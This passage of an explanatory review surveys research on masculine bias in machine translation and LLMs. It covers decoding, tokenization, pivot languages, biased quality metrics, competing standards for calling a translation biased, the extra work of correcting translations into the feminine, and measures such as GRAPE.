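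These figures probably overstate the effect of search. To bring both methods to the same BLEU score of 16.2, the researchers trained the sampling version fully but stopped training the beam search version after a third of one pass through the data. A barely trained system may fail to produce "she" because it has hardly learned the word. The comparison of fully trained systems is more reliable, and search also shifted their output towards masculine pronouns in translations from German or French into English.

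Translation from English into German shows that search favours frequent words, whatever their gender. German *sie* is more common than *er* ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or, with a capital letter, the polite "you". Search raised the share of *sie* in the system's German output, but many of those pronouns would have meant "they" or "you", so the increase doesn't mean that the output mentioned more women.

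Sampling helps only if the feminine has a reasonable probability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) drew 128 translations of a sentence about a mechanic who called to say that "they" had completed the repair. They did this for Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, and the mechanic was masculine in every translation. If the feminine had even a 5% chance each time, 128 attempts would almost certainly have produced it. Their method excluded very improbable words, so the feminine may have had a probability too small to appear in the samples.

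When the sentence said "she" instead, the Spanish system made "mechanic" feminine in 43 of the 128 translations, the Ukrainian system in 72, and the Russian system in none. For a job this stereotyped, the systems' probabilities heavily favored masculine forms even before any search took place.

Most experiments on search used dedicated translation systems. LLM services often sample their output at a setting that makes likely words even more likely, so their behaviour may fall between that of beam search and ordinary sampling. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues found a consensus that masculine defaults and stereotypes persist in LLMs too, so abandoning beam search has evidently not been enough to remove them.

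### Losing rare words

The feminine form is often the rarer of a masculine-feminine pair, and machine translation tends to lose rare words of every kind. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) trained statistical and neural systems on European Parliament debates, then had them translate the English sentences from the training data. Because that data included a human translation of each sentence, the researchers attributed any loss of vocabulary to the systems and not to unfamiliar material.

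The human French translations contained about 131,000 different words. Roughly a third of these never appeared in the statistical system's output, and two thirds never appeared in the output of the better of the two neural systems. Words that were common in the human translations became more common in the systems' output. For example, Spanish has several translations of "picture", including *imagen*, *foto* and *fotografías*. All the systems used *imagen* even more than the human translators had, and the least frequent alternatives disappeared.

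This resembles what happens when *enseignant* replaces *enseignante*. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain the overuse of masculine forms, but they didn't count masculine and feminine words, so the link to gender is a hypothesis. Their neural systems also handled only whole words, which made rare words harder to produce than in most neural systems, which can build them from smaller pieces.

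### Splitting words into pieces

Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to make these pieces. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the sequences that occur together most often, so a common word ends up as one piece and a rare word stays in several. In one training collection, Italian *chiesto*, the masculine form of "asked", occurred 884 times and formed a single piece. The feminine *chiesta* occurred 36 times and was split into *chie* and *sta*.

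In *How to Split*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the method of splitting words affects gender in translation. They compared five methods, using speech translation systems that differed only in how they split French or Italian words. The table shows how often two of these methods gave the right gender to words describing the speaker.

| Splitting method | Women, French | Women, Italian | Men, French | Men, Italian |
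|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 37.2% | 33.2% | 75.4% | 88.5% |
| Single characters | 48.2% | 48.3% | 74.8% | 85.1% |

Splitting text into single characters made the output much more accurate for women and slightly less accurate for men. It also lowered the average BLEU score by 1.4 points in French and 0.6 in Italian, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would choose the method that misgenders more women.

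The results don't support the idea that feminine words are produced less often because they need more pieces, each giving the system another chance to choose something else. One method of splitting words added the most extra pieces to French feminine words and still got the best result for women speaking about themselves, at 49.1%. Systems with more varied vocabulary in their output also weren't consistently more accurate on gender, which counts against the idea that masculine output is just another case of lost rare words.

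Gaido and colleagues think the key factor is whether the gender ending is a separate piece. Byte-pair encoding split French *adoptée*, the feminine of "adopted", into *adop* and *tée*, and the masculine *adopté* into *adop* and *té*. The more accurate method split off the final *-e* that marks the feminine. A system trained on many words with this separate *-e* could learn what it does in general, instead of learning each feminine word individually. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a manual reading of only 50 sentences from each system.

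A second experiment, on written text, found that word frequency matters more than splitting. Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, studied translations of 40 profession names from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Feminine forms had more pieces than masculine ones, and systems tended to translate words with more pieces less accurately. But rarity itself causes words to have more pieces. Once the researchers accounted for how often each form occurred in the training text, the number of pieces no longer had a significant effect in any of the three languages.

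Iluz and colleagues also gave the systems extra training on equal numbers of masculine and feminine examples, which narrowed the gap in accuracy between masculine and feminine forms. Adding the profession names to the vocabulary as whole words, so that the systems no longer split them, brought little further benefit in German and worsened both the gap and overall translation quality in Hebrew.

The two studies are compatible. Both found that the number of pieces a word is split into is not itself the problem. Gaido and colleagues changed how a system splits its entire vocabulary, which could affect what it learns about endings, while Iluz and colleagues changed only a short list of nouns. The splitting method may therefore contribute to masculine output, but Iluz and colleagues give more weight to the shortage of feminine forms in the training text.

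### Shared networks

A company that offers many languages can train a separate encoder and decoder for each one or share a single network among them. According to Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 review, Costa-jussà and colleagues found in 2020 that shared networks keep less information about gender when they encode the source sentence, and so produce fewer feminine forms. Such a system may write "he" for a woman because its encoder kept too little information from the word "she".

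Gaido and colleagues found indirect evidence that the encoder matters. They trained one encoder with two decoders, one producing byte-pair pieces and the other single characters. The byte-pair decoder's accuracy for Italian women speaking about themselves rose from 33% to 52%, although the two decoders never exchanged information. The encoder had presumably learned to keep more information about gender because the character decoder used it. In French, accuracy rose only from 37% to 41%.

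However, sharing a network doesn't always mean worse results for women. One system that Conti and colleagues studied handled several target languages, while the others handled one each. The multilingual system gave the correct gender to 77% to 81% of words describing women speakers, compared with 39% to 50% for the others. The systems also had different kinds of encoder, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing, but it shows that other design decisions can outweigh that effect.

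### English as an intermediate step

Some systems translate between two languages by going through English, because texts paired with English are much easier to find. This can remove information that both languages express. A woman who writes *sono stanca* ("I am tired") in Italian marks her gender with the final *-a*. The English "I am tired" drops that mark, so the system has to guess between the masculine *fatigué* and the feminine *fatiguée* when it translates the English into French.

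Translating through English loses only the information that English doesn't carry. If the Italian has *lei è stanca*, "she is tired", the English pronoun keeps the gender and the French can be correct. Gender is most likely to be lost when people talk about themselves or when only a noun such as *l'enseignante* marks the person's gender.

Translating through English can also add a gender that neither the source nor the target language requires. Finnish *Hän on hammaslääkäri* means that someone is a dentist, without specifying their gender. Spanish can also leave it open with *Es dentista*, because it doesn't need a subject pronoun and *dentista* has one form for everyone. But if the system first produces "He is a dentist" in English, it may then produce *Él es dentista* in Spanish. A test of the English-to-Spanish step alone would find no error, because that step translated "he" correctly.

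These errors come from translating indirectly, not from Italian, Finnish or Spanish grammar. Developers can avoid them by using a system that translates directly, such as M2M100, which covers any pair among 100 languages and is one of the models Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested. A direct system can still produce masculine forms for other reasons, but its input at least includes the Italian *-a*.

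### Quality scores that favour the masculine

Developers can't have people read every translation, so they use programs to score them. Some, such as BLEU, compare a translation with a human one. Others, known as quality estimation metrics, use only the source text and the translation. Developers use these scores to choose between systems, filter training data and monitor services already in use, so a bias in the scores can carry over into the output.

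*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis et al., 2025) tested ten translation metrics as part of the 2025 evaluation at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. An LLM took short texts in English, Finnish and Turkish that mention an occupation without specifying gender, and translated each one twice into each of eleven languages with grammatical gender. The two versions were meant to differ only in gender, as in *il professore* and *la professoressa*. An unbiased metric should score both about the same.

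Every metric scored the two versions significantly differently. The masculine versions scored higher overall, but the scores also reflected occupational stereotypes. The preference for masculine versions was strongest for occupations such as ships' engineers and plumbers, while the feminine version scored higher on average for some stereotypically female occupations, including midwives, child care workers and fashion models. The largest average preference for a feminine version was less than half the size of the tenth largest for a masculine one.

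The size of the preference is harder to determine. Filandrianos and colleagues express the differences as percentages of each metric's range of scores, and for one metric the average difference is 104% of the range. An average that large would be impossible if the range covered all the individual scores, so these percentages can't be read as shares of the full scale.

*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divided the score of the feminine version by that of the masculine version for five existing metrics and six target languages. The feminine version scored lower in all 30 combinations. Most ratios were between 0.96 and 1, and the lowest was 0.90, for one metric in French.

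Even a 1% difference can matter. A program choosing between two otherwise identical translations will take the masculine one whether it leads by 1% or by 10%, so a small but consistent lead produces uniformly masculine output, as in the worked example. The difference matters less when the translations also vary in other ways, because a real error usually outweighs a 1% lead.

Zaranis and colleagues (2025), cited by Jang and colleagues, found that metrics sometimes score a masculine translation higher even when the source clearly refers to a woman. French and Spanish grammars prescribe the masculine when the gender is unknown, so a careful human judge might also score the masculine higher in that case, but this does not justify the metrics' preference when the source specifies a gender.

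In their own test, Jang and colleagues counted how often each of five metrics gave the higher score to the translation with the correct gender. All five did so at least 94% of the time in German. In Hindi, one did so only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and in Arabic another did so only 34% of the time. These figures don't show how many of the errors favoured the masculine, but a developer who relied on either metric in the language where it did poorly would often prefer a system that gets people's gender wrong.

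Wording that avoids gender also scored lower than gendered wording, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.99 in German, Spanish and Italian. A developer who teaches a system to write "the teaching staff" instead of a masculine noun may therefore lower its score, even though the source doesn't specify a gender.

### Bias that emerges in use

A system designed for single sentences may work well on its test set but fail when a user gives it an interview that introduces a woman in the first paragraph and calls her "the professor" afterwards. Researchers could easily overlook this problem, since 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues studied translation one sentence at a time.

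In speech translation, the better system in the study by Conti and colleagues often got women's gender right by using cues in the voice. Such a system will score well on a test in which voices match expectations, but it can misgender a transgender speaker, or anyone whose voice doesn't fit what it has learned about women and men. Conti and colleagues advise against using the voice to decide a speaker's gender, as do Gaido and colleagues, although it improved accuracy in both groups' tests.

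Published translations could also become training text for later systems. Suppose that a quarter of the next collection comes from the system in the worked example, and the rest is as before. For the occupation with equal numbers of women and men, the masculine share of the text rises from 60% to 70%. For the nurses, it falls from 36% to 27%. Both shares move further from an even split, so the next system would assign a higher probability to the same choices, even though neither the occupations nor human writers' habits had changed.

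Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained some of their systems partly on machine-translated text, and the variety of vocabulary didn't consistently fall. But only the English side of that data was machine-translated. People produced the French and Spanish sentences from which the systems learned to write, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when systems learn to write from masculine machine output.

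## When a masculine translation counts as biased

In their 2021 review, Savoldi and colleagues follow Friedman and Nissenbaum in calling a translation system biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people or groups in favour of others. "Systematically" rules out chance mistakes, and researchers can test for it by counting. "Unfairly" is harder to test because researchers must first decide what a fair translation would be.

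Researchers disagree about when a masculine translation counts as biased. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe bias and fairness as "essentially contested concepts". Edenberg and Wood, in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, observe that computer scientists, legal scholars and ethicists often mean different things by "bias". In statistics, the word can mean just a consistent departure from an expected value. A researcher who finds such a departure in translations still has to explain why the expected value was fair. Work on translation offers four main standards: fidelity to the source, the norm of the target language, the real shares of women and men in a role, and equal treatment of both.

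### Four yardsticks

A faithful translation keeps whatever gender the original gives, so using "he" for someone whom the source calls "she" is an error. Under a stricter standard of fidelity, adding a gender that the source doesn't state is also an error, so both *l'enseignant* and *l'enseignante* are wrong for a teacher of unknown gender. But because both are equally wrong, this standard can't be used to distinguish a system that always writes the masculine from one that alternates.

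A translation follows the norm of the target language if a careful writer of that language would write it that way. By this norm, a French translation can use the default *l'enseignant* for a teacher of unknown gender, but should not make a nurse of unknown gender feminine. Researchers disagree about how far the norm justifies masculine translations. Murillo and colleagues partly attribute the masculine forms in translations from Basque to the masculine default, but still describe the result as bias. The annotation rules in *ConGA* make no exception for the default, so annotators must label an Italian masculine as masculine even if the writer may have meant it to include everyone.

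In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) prefer to compare translations with the actual shares of women and men in each occupation. Few occupations employ equal numbers of both, so they argue that output that departs from 50:50 may simply reflect the world. They count a system as biased when it amplifies existing segregation between jobs. If 60% of the people in an occupation are women, "she" is wrong for 40 workers in every 100 and "he" for 60, so a system that has to guess should write "she".

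This argument assumes that the people in texts resemble the workforce. It also treats a translation as a prediction of the person's gender, but a reader who sees "she" will normally assume that the author specified a woman. Farkas and Németh count a system as unbiased if it writes "she" every time for this occupation, although that amplifies the imbalance in the workforce. They allow it because Google Translate gave one fixed answer to each sentence and could not have done better.

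Equal treatment requires a system to handle masculine and feminine alike when the source gives no reason to prefer either, so favoring the feminine also violates it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues designed their measure so that a system scores as more biased if attempted correction makes it overuse the feminine in ambiguous sentences.

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) measures systems against both equal gender shares and real-world ones, drawing on *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022). *The Bias Dilemma* argues that removing bias from language systems often removes useful information too, while leaving the bias in can perpetuate or amplify it. The loss of information seems less serious in translation than in some other tasks. A sentence about a nurse of unspecified gender contains no information about how many nurses are women, so using masculine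 and feminine forms equally often when translating such sentences loses nothing from the source.

### One set of translations, several verdicts

In April 2020, Farkas and Németh used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences such as *ő egy orvos*, "he or she is a doctor", into English. For 100 of the jobs in these sentences, they had census figures and a survey in which 1,000 Hungarian adults rated how masculine or feminine jobs seemed. Their error counts imply that the system wrote "he" for 80 of these jobs and "she" for 20, but whether those choices count as biased depends on the standard they are compared with.

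| Yardstick | Verdict on the 100 translations |
|---|---|
| Fidelity: don't contradict the source | None wrong |
| Fidelity: don't add a gender | All 100 wrong |
| Norm: generic "he" | 20 wrong (every "she") |
| Norm: singular "they" | All 100 wrong |
| Real shares: Hungarian census | 30 wrong |
| Public perception of each job | 20 wrong (17 "he", 3 "she") |
| Equal treatment | 80 "he" to 20 "she", not 50 to 50 |

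Farkas and Németh also used public perception as a measure of real life, and the translations matched it more closely than they matched the census. But only 20% of respondents said they had judged the jobs by how many women and men do them. If public perception were the standard, a system that reproduced the public's stereotypes exactly would count as unbiased. The survey is therefore more useful for finding out what a system has learned than for deciding what is fair.

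The real shares of men and women in a job also vary by country. Prates and colleagues compared translations only with US employment figures. Farkas and Németh also used Hungarian figures, since a system may learn from texts written in either society. In their full set of jobs, 35% had the wrong pronoun by Hungarian figures and 44% by American ones. Part of that difference may arise because the American statistics covered fewer occupations.

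When Google Translate gave a gender in French to workers whose gender was ambiguous, it made about 96% of them masculine, according to figures from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues. An even split would have made 50% masculine, and matching French employment statistics would have made about 51% masculine, so the system heavily overused the masculine by either standard. Although the two standards nearly agree on average, they can differ for particular jobs.

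Murillo and colleagues' Basque-to-Spanish translations show that whether a translation counts as biased depends on the standard used. Several systems made nurses mostly feminine, only 18% more often than Basque employment statistics would predict. This result is nearly acceptable if translations should match real employment shares, but biased if they should treat women and men equally. Housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, came out masculine about 85% of the time. That is biased by both standards and defensible only under the grammatical norm that treats the masculine as the default.

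### Hard cases

French has *l'acteur* and *l'actrice* for "the actor". Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues hold that if nothing in the source indicates gender, neither translation is biased on its own, because both are equally valid. Matching the real shares of men and women, or treating the two equally, are standards for proportions, so they can't show whether a single translation is biased. One output is also poor evidence of how a system usually translates. Farkas and Németh found that starting the Hungarian sentence with a capital letter, or leaving out the optional word for "a", could change the pronoun in the English translation.

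A masculine translation is much more clearly biased when the source identifies the person as a woman. One English sentence in the *ConGA* data concerns women who had to leave their jobs once they got married, because their husbands wouldn't let "them" work. Two systems correctly used the feminine *sposate* for "married" but then used the masculine *li* for "them". This is unfaithful to the source, and the Italian norm of using the masculine for groups of mixed or unknown gender doesn't apply, because everyone in the group is a woman. Employment figures are also irrelevant, since the systems didn't need to guess the gender.

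*ConGA* calls such cases errors and reserves the word "bias" for genders that a system adds when the source is ambiguous. But errors can also be biased if they fall mainly on one group. When the source specified a person's gender and mBART's translation also gave one, the system made 22% of feminine references masculine but only 1% of masculine references feminine.

The masculine is easiest to defend for a mixed group in French. If "the neighbours" are nine women and a man, the female majority doesn't justify *les voisines*, which leaves out the man. The norm requires *les voisins*. Grammatically, this keeps the meaning, although experiments suggest that French readers will think of the men more readily than the women. The convention can still be criticised for treating women and men unequally, but that criticism applies to French usage, which a human translator would normally follow too.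 A French editor would accept the translation, so it is hard to call the system biased for producing it.

Suppose a historian writes "the bishops were tired" about a medieval church council. The sentence doesn't state anyone's gender, but a competent reader knows that the bishops were men, so the French translation should use the masculine *fatigués*. A rule that made half of them women would falsify the history. Equal treatment is therefore reasonable only where the context leaves gender open. Farkas and Németh excluded religious occupations from their list because these jobs determine a person's gender or are strongly related to it. They also compared the translations of military jobs with the Hungarian census and found no bias.

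For older texts, the real shares of women and men in an occupation have to come from the period the text describes. Present-day figures would make most nineteenth-century secretaries women, although the word then suggested a man. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues think that current systems often reproduce the division of labour of several decades ago. This is a fault when translating current news, but it could give the right gender in a novel from the 1950s.

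A masculine default is harder to defend for "I am tired" than for "the teacher". The default covers people whose gender the writer doesn't know, but speakers generally know their own, and an Italian woman who writes *sono stanco* instead of *sono stanca* makes a grammatical mistake. Job statistics don't apply either, and about half of all speakers are women, so always using the masculine is biased whether the standard is matching real gender shares or treating men and women equally. A system that always writes *stanco* is correct only for men, even though it never contradicts the English.

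Most of the standards for judging bias do not fully account for a non-binary person, someone who is neither a woman nor a man. If the source calls this person "they", masculine and feminine translations are both unfaithful. Employment statistics mostly count only women and men, as Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues acknowledge. A system that divides its output evenly between masculine and feminine would treat women and men equally but still misgender this person every time. The linguistic norm may not offer a suitable form either. For example, the Real Academia Española has rejected official use of new non-binary forms, according to the 2021 review.

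A translation system can mistranslate a gender-neutral pronoun even when the target language has a direct equivalent. Bengali pronouns don't distinguish gender, so the language has an equivalent of singular "they". In *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024) describe testing the language model GPT-3 on 50 English sentences beginning "They are a", each about one person's job. GPT-3 used a plural Bengali pronoun instead of the singular one. When translating into English, it turned neutral Bengali pronouns into "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses.

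Ghosh and Chatterjee also report a growing movement to use *shikshak*, traditionally the word for a male teacher, for teachers of any gender. If Bengali readers come to understand it that way, *shikshak* will be the inclusive choice, and only *shikshika* will specify the teacher's gender.

### Why a pattern can be unfair

Imagine an employer who often has to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, and always hires the man. This rule for breaking ties is unfair, even though no rejected woman can show that the employer should have chosen her over the man. A translation system that always chooses *l'acteur* over *l'actrice* when either would be correct follows the same kind of rule, and one can object to it even if no individual translation is wrong.

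Evidence for such a rule has to come from many translations. In the *ConGA* data, the system TowerLLM made 215 ambiguous references masculine and 35 feminine. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested translation systems on 9,805 short English texts covering 436 occupations, about 22 texts for each. On average, the systems gave 293 of the occupations the same gender in every text, although the texts ranged from news reports to conversations.

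The comparison with the employer is imperfect because a rejected candidate loses a job, whereas an actor in an invented sentence loses nothing. Someone who objects to the pattern therefore has to explain whom it harms. McClure and Wald (2022), in *Algorithmic Microaggressions*, argue that algorithms can inflict microaggressions, small slights against members of marginalized groups. Much of the harm from such slights comes from repetition. A human translator who prefers the masculine affects the readers of a few books, but a popular translation service produces the same pattern for everyone who uses it.

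All the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested made nurses and midwives mostly feminine. Defenders of the grammatical norm can argue that careful French writers would also use the masculine for every actor of unknown gender, but the norm doesn't explain these feminine translations.

An overall average can also hide differences between jobs. For jobs that people consider feminine, one system's French output was about 54% masculine, which looks nearly equal. But across all occupations, only about 30 had a masculine share between 30% and 70% in the systems' output. The 54% average therefore probably combines jobs almost always translated as feminine with others almost always translated as masculine. A test of equal treatment has to look at each job separately.

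### Harms of depiction and harms of service

Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 review uses Kate Crawford's distinction between representational and allocational harm. Representational harm concerns how a system depicts a group. One form is under-representation, when women appear less often than they should or non-binary people don't appear at all. Another is stereotyping, when a system makes teachers feminine and lecturers masculine. Allocational harm concerns who gets resources or opportunities, such as a service that works well.

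Ghosh and Chatterjee give a hypothetical example of representational harm. A Bengali novelist writes about a woman doctor, and the English translation makes her a man. Readers no longer see a woman in a respected profession, and the novelist has to convince them that the doctor isn't male. Readers may not suspect a mistake, because machine translations often read fluently even when they are wrong.

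The further effects are less certain. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues state that such translations influence hiring, career aspirations and pay, but their experiment measured only the gender of translated words. The experiments on masculine job titles make some effect on aspirations plausible, but they didn't use machine translations.

Allocational harm is easier to measure, because researchers can compare what different users get from the same service. Murillo and colleagues translated sentences about women and matching sentences about men into Basque, which rarely marks gender, and found few significant differences in quality. But in a translation into a language such as Italian, a woman may have to correct every word that describes her.

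### The extra work of feminine translations

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work those corrections take. They first reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 had involved people in their assessments, mostly as judges of the output rather than as users. They then asked 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German.

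The team used three sources of sentences:

- Wikipedia biographies that don't state the person's gender, as in "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor".
- Wikipedia biographies that do state it, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore".
- Talks in which speakers refer to themselves without stating their gender.

For each combination of text, language and type of participant, two different participants corrected the translation of each of 250 sentences, one making the person feminine and the other making the person masculine. Every participant made both kinds of correction, so that one slow or fussy person would not distort the comparison. Participants were asked to make only essential corrections. Software recorded the time they took, and the team calculated an edit rate, roughly the number of changes per 100 words.

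| Sentences and participants | Time, feminine (h:min) | Time, masculine (h:min) | Edit rate, feminine | Edit rate, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated, professionals | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, talks, professionals | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, gender not stated, professionals | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, gender not stated, professionals | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
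| German, gender not stated, professionals | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, gender not stated, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

On average, the feminine versions took just over twice as long and about 3.2 times as many edits. (The paper's summary gives four times as many edits, but its averages give the lower figure.) Participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 64 to make them masculine.

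The first row measures failures of fidelity. The English used "she" or otherwise identified a woman, yet the feminine versions took 36% longer than the masculine ones. In the other rows, Google Translate had no way to determine the person's gender, so any single answer would have left extra work for somebody. The objection there is unequal treatment, because the system left most of that work to people who needed feminine forms.

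The students changed almost nothing except gendered words, so their results come closest to isolating the effect of gender. Professionals also improved other parts of the sentences, which added time to both versions and reduced the relative difference between them.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what the Italian corrections would cost a customer. They assumed an ordinary translation rate of €0.09 per word, with the customer paying 35% of that rate when the edit rate is below 10 and 40% when it is between 10 and 20. For about 5,600 words, the masculine version would cost €177.30 and the feminine one €202.63, or 14% more. If the translator instead charges a fixed price per word, both versions cost €177.30 and the translator does the additional work on the feminine one without extra pay.

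The 14% price difference depends heavily on the price scheme. The average edit rate for the feminine versions was 10.92, just above the threshold. Two of the three Italian samples had feminine edit rates of about 8, so on their own, their feminine and masculine versions would have cost the same. The difference in working time is better evidence of a burden than the difference in price.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to that extra work. The gap in BLEU scores between the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence correlated only weakly with the gap in human effort (−0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time), so a developer who narrows the BLEU gap can't assume that women will have much less to correct.

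Every sentence required at least one gendered word, as biographies and CVs often do, so the gap would probably be smaller in texts that mention fewer people. The study covered only masculine and feminine forms and a single system, Google Translate, so it doesn't show how much correction LLM output needs. The participants were correcting texts about other people, knew which gender each person should have, and could recognise the wrong forms. A woman who knows little Italian might spend no time correcting her translated biography, because she wouldn't notice that it describes a man.

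## What tests of translation systems have found

Suppose a Spanish translation calls a woman *el ingeniero*, the masculine for "the engineer". The system may use the masculine for nearly everyone, it may associate engineers with men, or it may have ignored a "she" in the source. One translation can't show which fault is responsible, so researchers change the source sentence and compare the results. They can remove every clue to gender to measure a masculine skew, change the occupation to detect stereotyping, and swap "he" for "she" to find out whether the system uses the gender stated in the source.

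### Masculine forms when the gender is unknown

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put each of 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into a simple sentence, such as the Hungarian for "he or she is a doctor". They used 12 languages in which such sentences don't specify gender, and translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. On average, 59% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 12% a feminine one and 16% a neutral one. Their program found no pronoun in the rest.

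Women made up 36% of the workers in an average occupation on the list. Prates and colleagues compared this with the 12% of all translated sentences that had "she", which somewhat overstates the gap because some sentences had neither "he" nor "she". Among those with one or the other, about 17% had "she", still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

The average also hides large differences between source languages.

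| Source language | Masculine pronoun | Feminine pronoun | Neutral pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 88% | 4% | 0% |
| Japanese | 67% | 0% | 24% |
| Hungarian | 58% | 34% | 0% |
| Finnish | 57% | 34% | 0% |
| Basque | 5% | 0% | 59% |

For Finnish and Hungarian, "she" made up 37% to 38% of the gendered pronouns, close to women's share of the US jobs. The occupations and the rules of English were the same for every source language, so neither can explain why Malay sentences produced so many more masculine pronouns than Finnish ones. The difference more likely came from the texts Google Translate had learned each language from.

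These figures are out of date. In December 2018, three months after the paper appeared online, Google began offering both a feminine and a masculine translation for some sentences. Farkas and Németh noted in 2020 that the feature worked for single sentences but not for several sentences together or whole documents. Later tests on longer texts still found a strong masculine skew.

### The GRAPE measure

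To compare systems, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues devised a measure called GRAPE, short for "Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs". It compares the share of masculine or feminine forms in the output with a reference share that the researcher chooses:

*GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share*

About 96% of the forms in Google Translate's French output are masculine. This is 92% more than an even split would give, for a score of (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.92. The score against French employment statistics is 0.89.

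With an even split as the reference, a score of 1 means every form is masculine, 0 means equal numbers and −1 means every form is feminine. The team tested six systems with English texts that didn't specify the workers' gender. All six strongly favoured the masculine in both French and Greek, with scores from 0.58 to 0.97, meaning that between 79% and 98.5% of forms were masculine. The larger of two versions of NLLB, Meta's translation system for about 200 languages, had the lowest score in both languages, while the smaller version scored above 0.9 in both.

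GRAPE scores are harder to interpret when the reference is an occupation's real workforce. Murillo and colleagues applied GRAPE to translations of 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French, with the workforce of the Basque Country as the reference. All 15 systems they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured the masculine. The table shows four occupations with some of the highest scores in Spanish. The last column is derived from the other two.

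| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Masculine GRAPE score | Masculine share of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% |

Housekeepers have by far the highest score, although the systems made them masculine less often than the other three occupations. This is because the formula divides by the reference share, and only 3.5% of housekeepers are men. A system that always used the masculine would score 27.6 for housekeepers but only 0.04 for an occupation in which 96.5% of workers are men. The scores are therefore useful for comparing systems on one occupation, but not for ranking occupations by how badly systems translate them.

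### Comparing models with French writers

Comparing a system's output with an even split or with employment statistics can't show whether the system uses the masculine more than people do. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) compared LLMs' use of the masculine with people's, but in original French writing rather than translation. They gave six LLMs everyday questions and instructions, after filtering out those about particular people, and searched the answers for masculine generics.

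About 28% of the answers contained a masculine generic when the prompt had none, compared with 79% when the prompt had one. Much of this difference probably arises because many answers to prompts without a masculine generic didn't mention people at all. Among those that did, 69% to 76% contained a masculine generic, and the models did not differ significantly from two collections of answers written by people.

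Counting nouns rather than answers gives a fairer measure of the prompt's effect. Masculine generics made up 54% to 59% of the models' nouns for people when the prompts contained none, and 77% to 80% when the prompts contained some. A user who writes *les étudiants* can therefore expect more masculine nouns in reply, although the two sets of prompts also covered different topics. Doyen and Todirascu compared human answers only with the models' answers to prompts without masculine generics. The human share was 61% in one collection and 65% in the other.

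Wording that names both sexes, such as *il ou elle*, made up less than 1% of the total for the models. Neutral nouns such as *personne* were much more common, at 15% to 18% after prompts without masculine generics. The figures for people were similar, at less than 1% for wording that names both sexes and 15% to 19% for neutral nouns.

When writing about people in general, these models used the masculine about as often as French speakers do. This supports the view that much of the masculine skew in French comes from an existing convention. But the researchers deliberately excluded references to specific individuals, for whom a masculine noun is hardest to defend as neutral.

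### Stereotyping by occupation

A test for stereotyping needs gender-neutral source words. One example in Prates and colleagues is the Hungarian word *ápolónő*, "nurse", which Google Translate rendered with "she". The word ends in *nő*, "woman", so "she" was correct. Farkas and Németh left such words out of their list of 742 occupations.

They compared the English pronouns with Hungarian census data. When most of the workers in an occupation were women, Google Translate wrote "he" 67% of the time. When most were men, it wrote "she" 14% of the time. A system that always used the masculine would have had rates of 100% and 0%, and one that always followed the majority would have had 0% for both. Google Translate partly defaulted to the masculine and partly chose the pronoun according to the job. They also added "good" or "bad" to the sentences, which affected the pronoun less than the occupation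 did.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues separated the effect of stereotypes from that of a default by sorting occupations into stereotypically masculine, neutral and stereotypically feminine groups, much as psychologists did in tests of French readers. A system that only followed stereotypes should score about 0 on the neutral group, while one that only used a default should score about the same on all three. The table gives the masculine GRAPE scores for French, with an even split as the reference.

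| System | Masculine occupations | Neutral occupations | Feminine occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Google Translate | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| NLLB, smaller version | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| EuroLLM | 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.09 |
| NLLB, larger version | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.23 |

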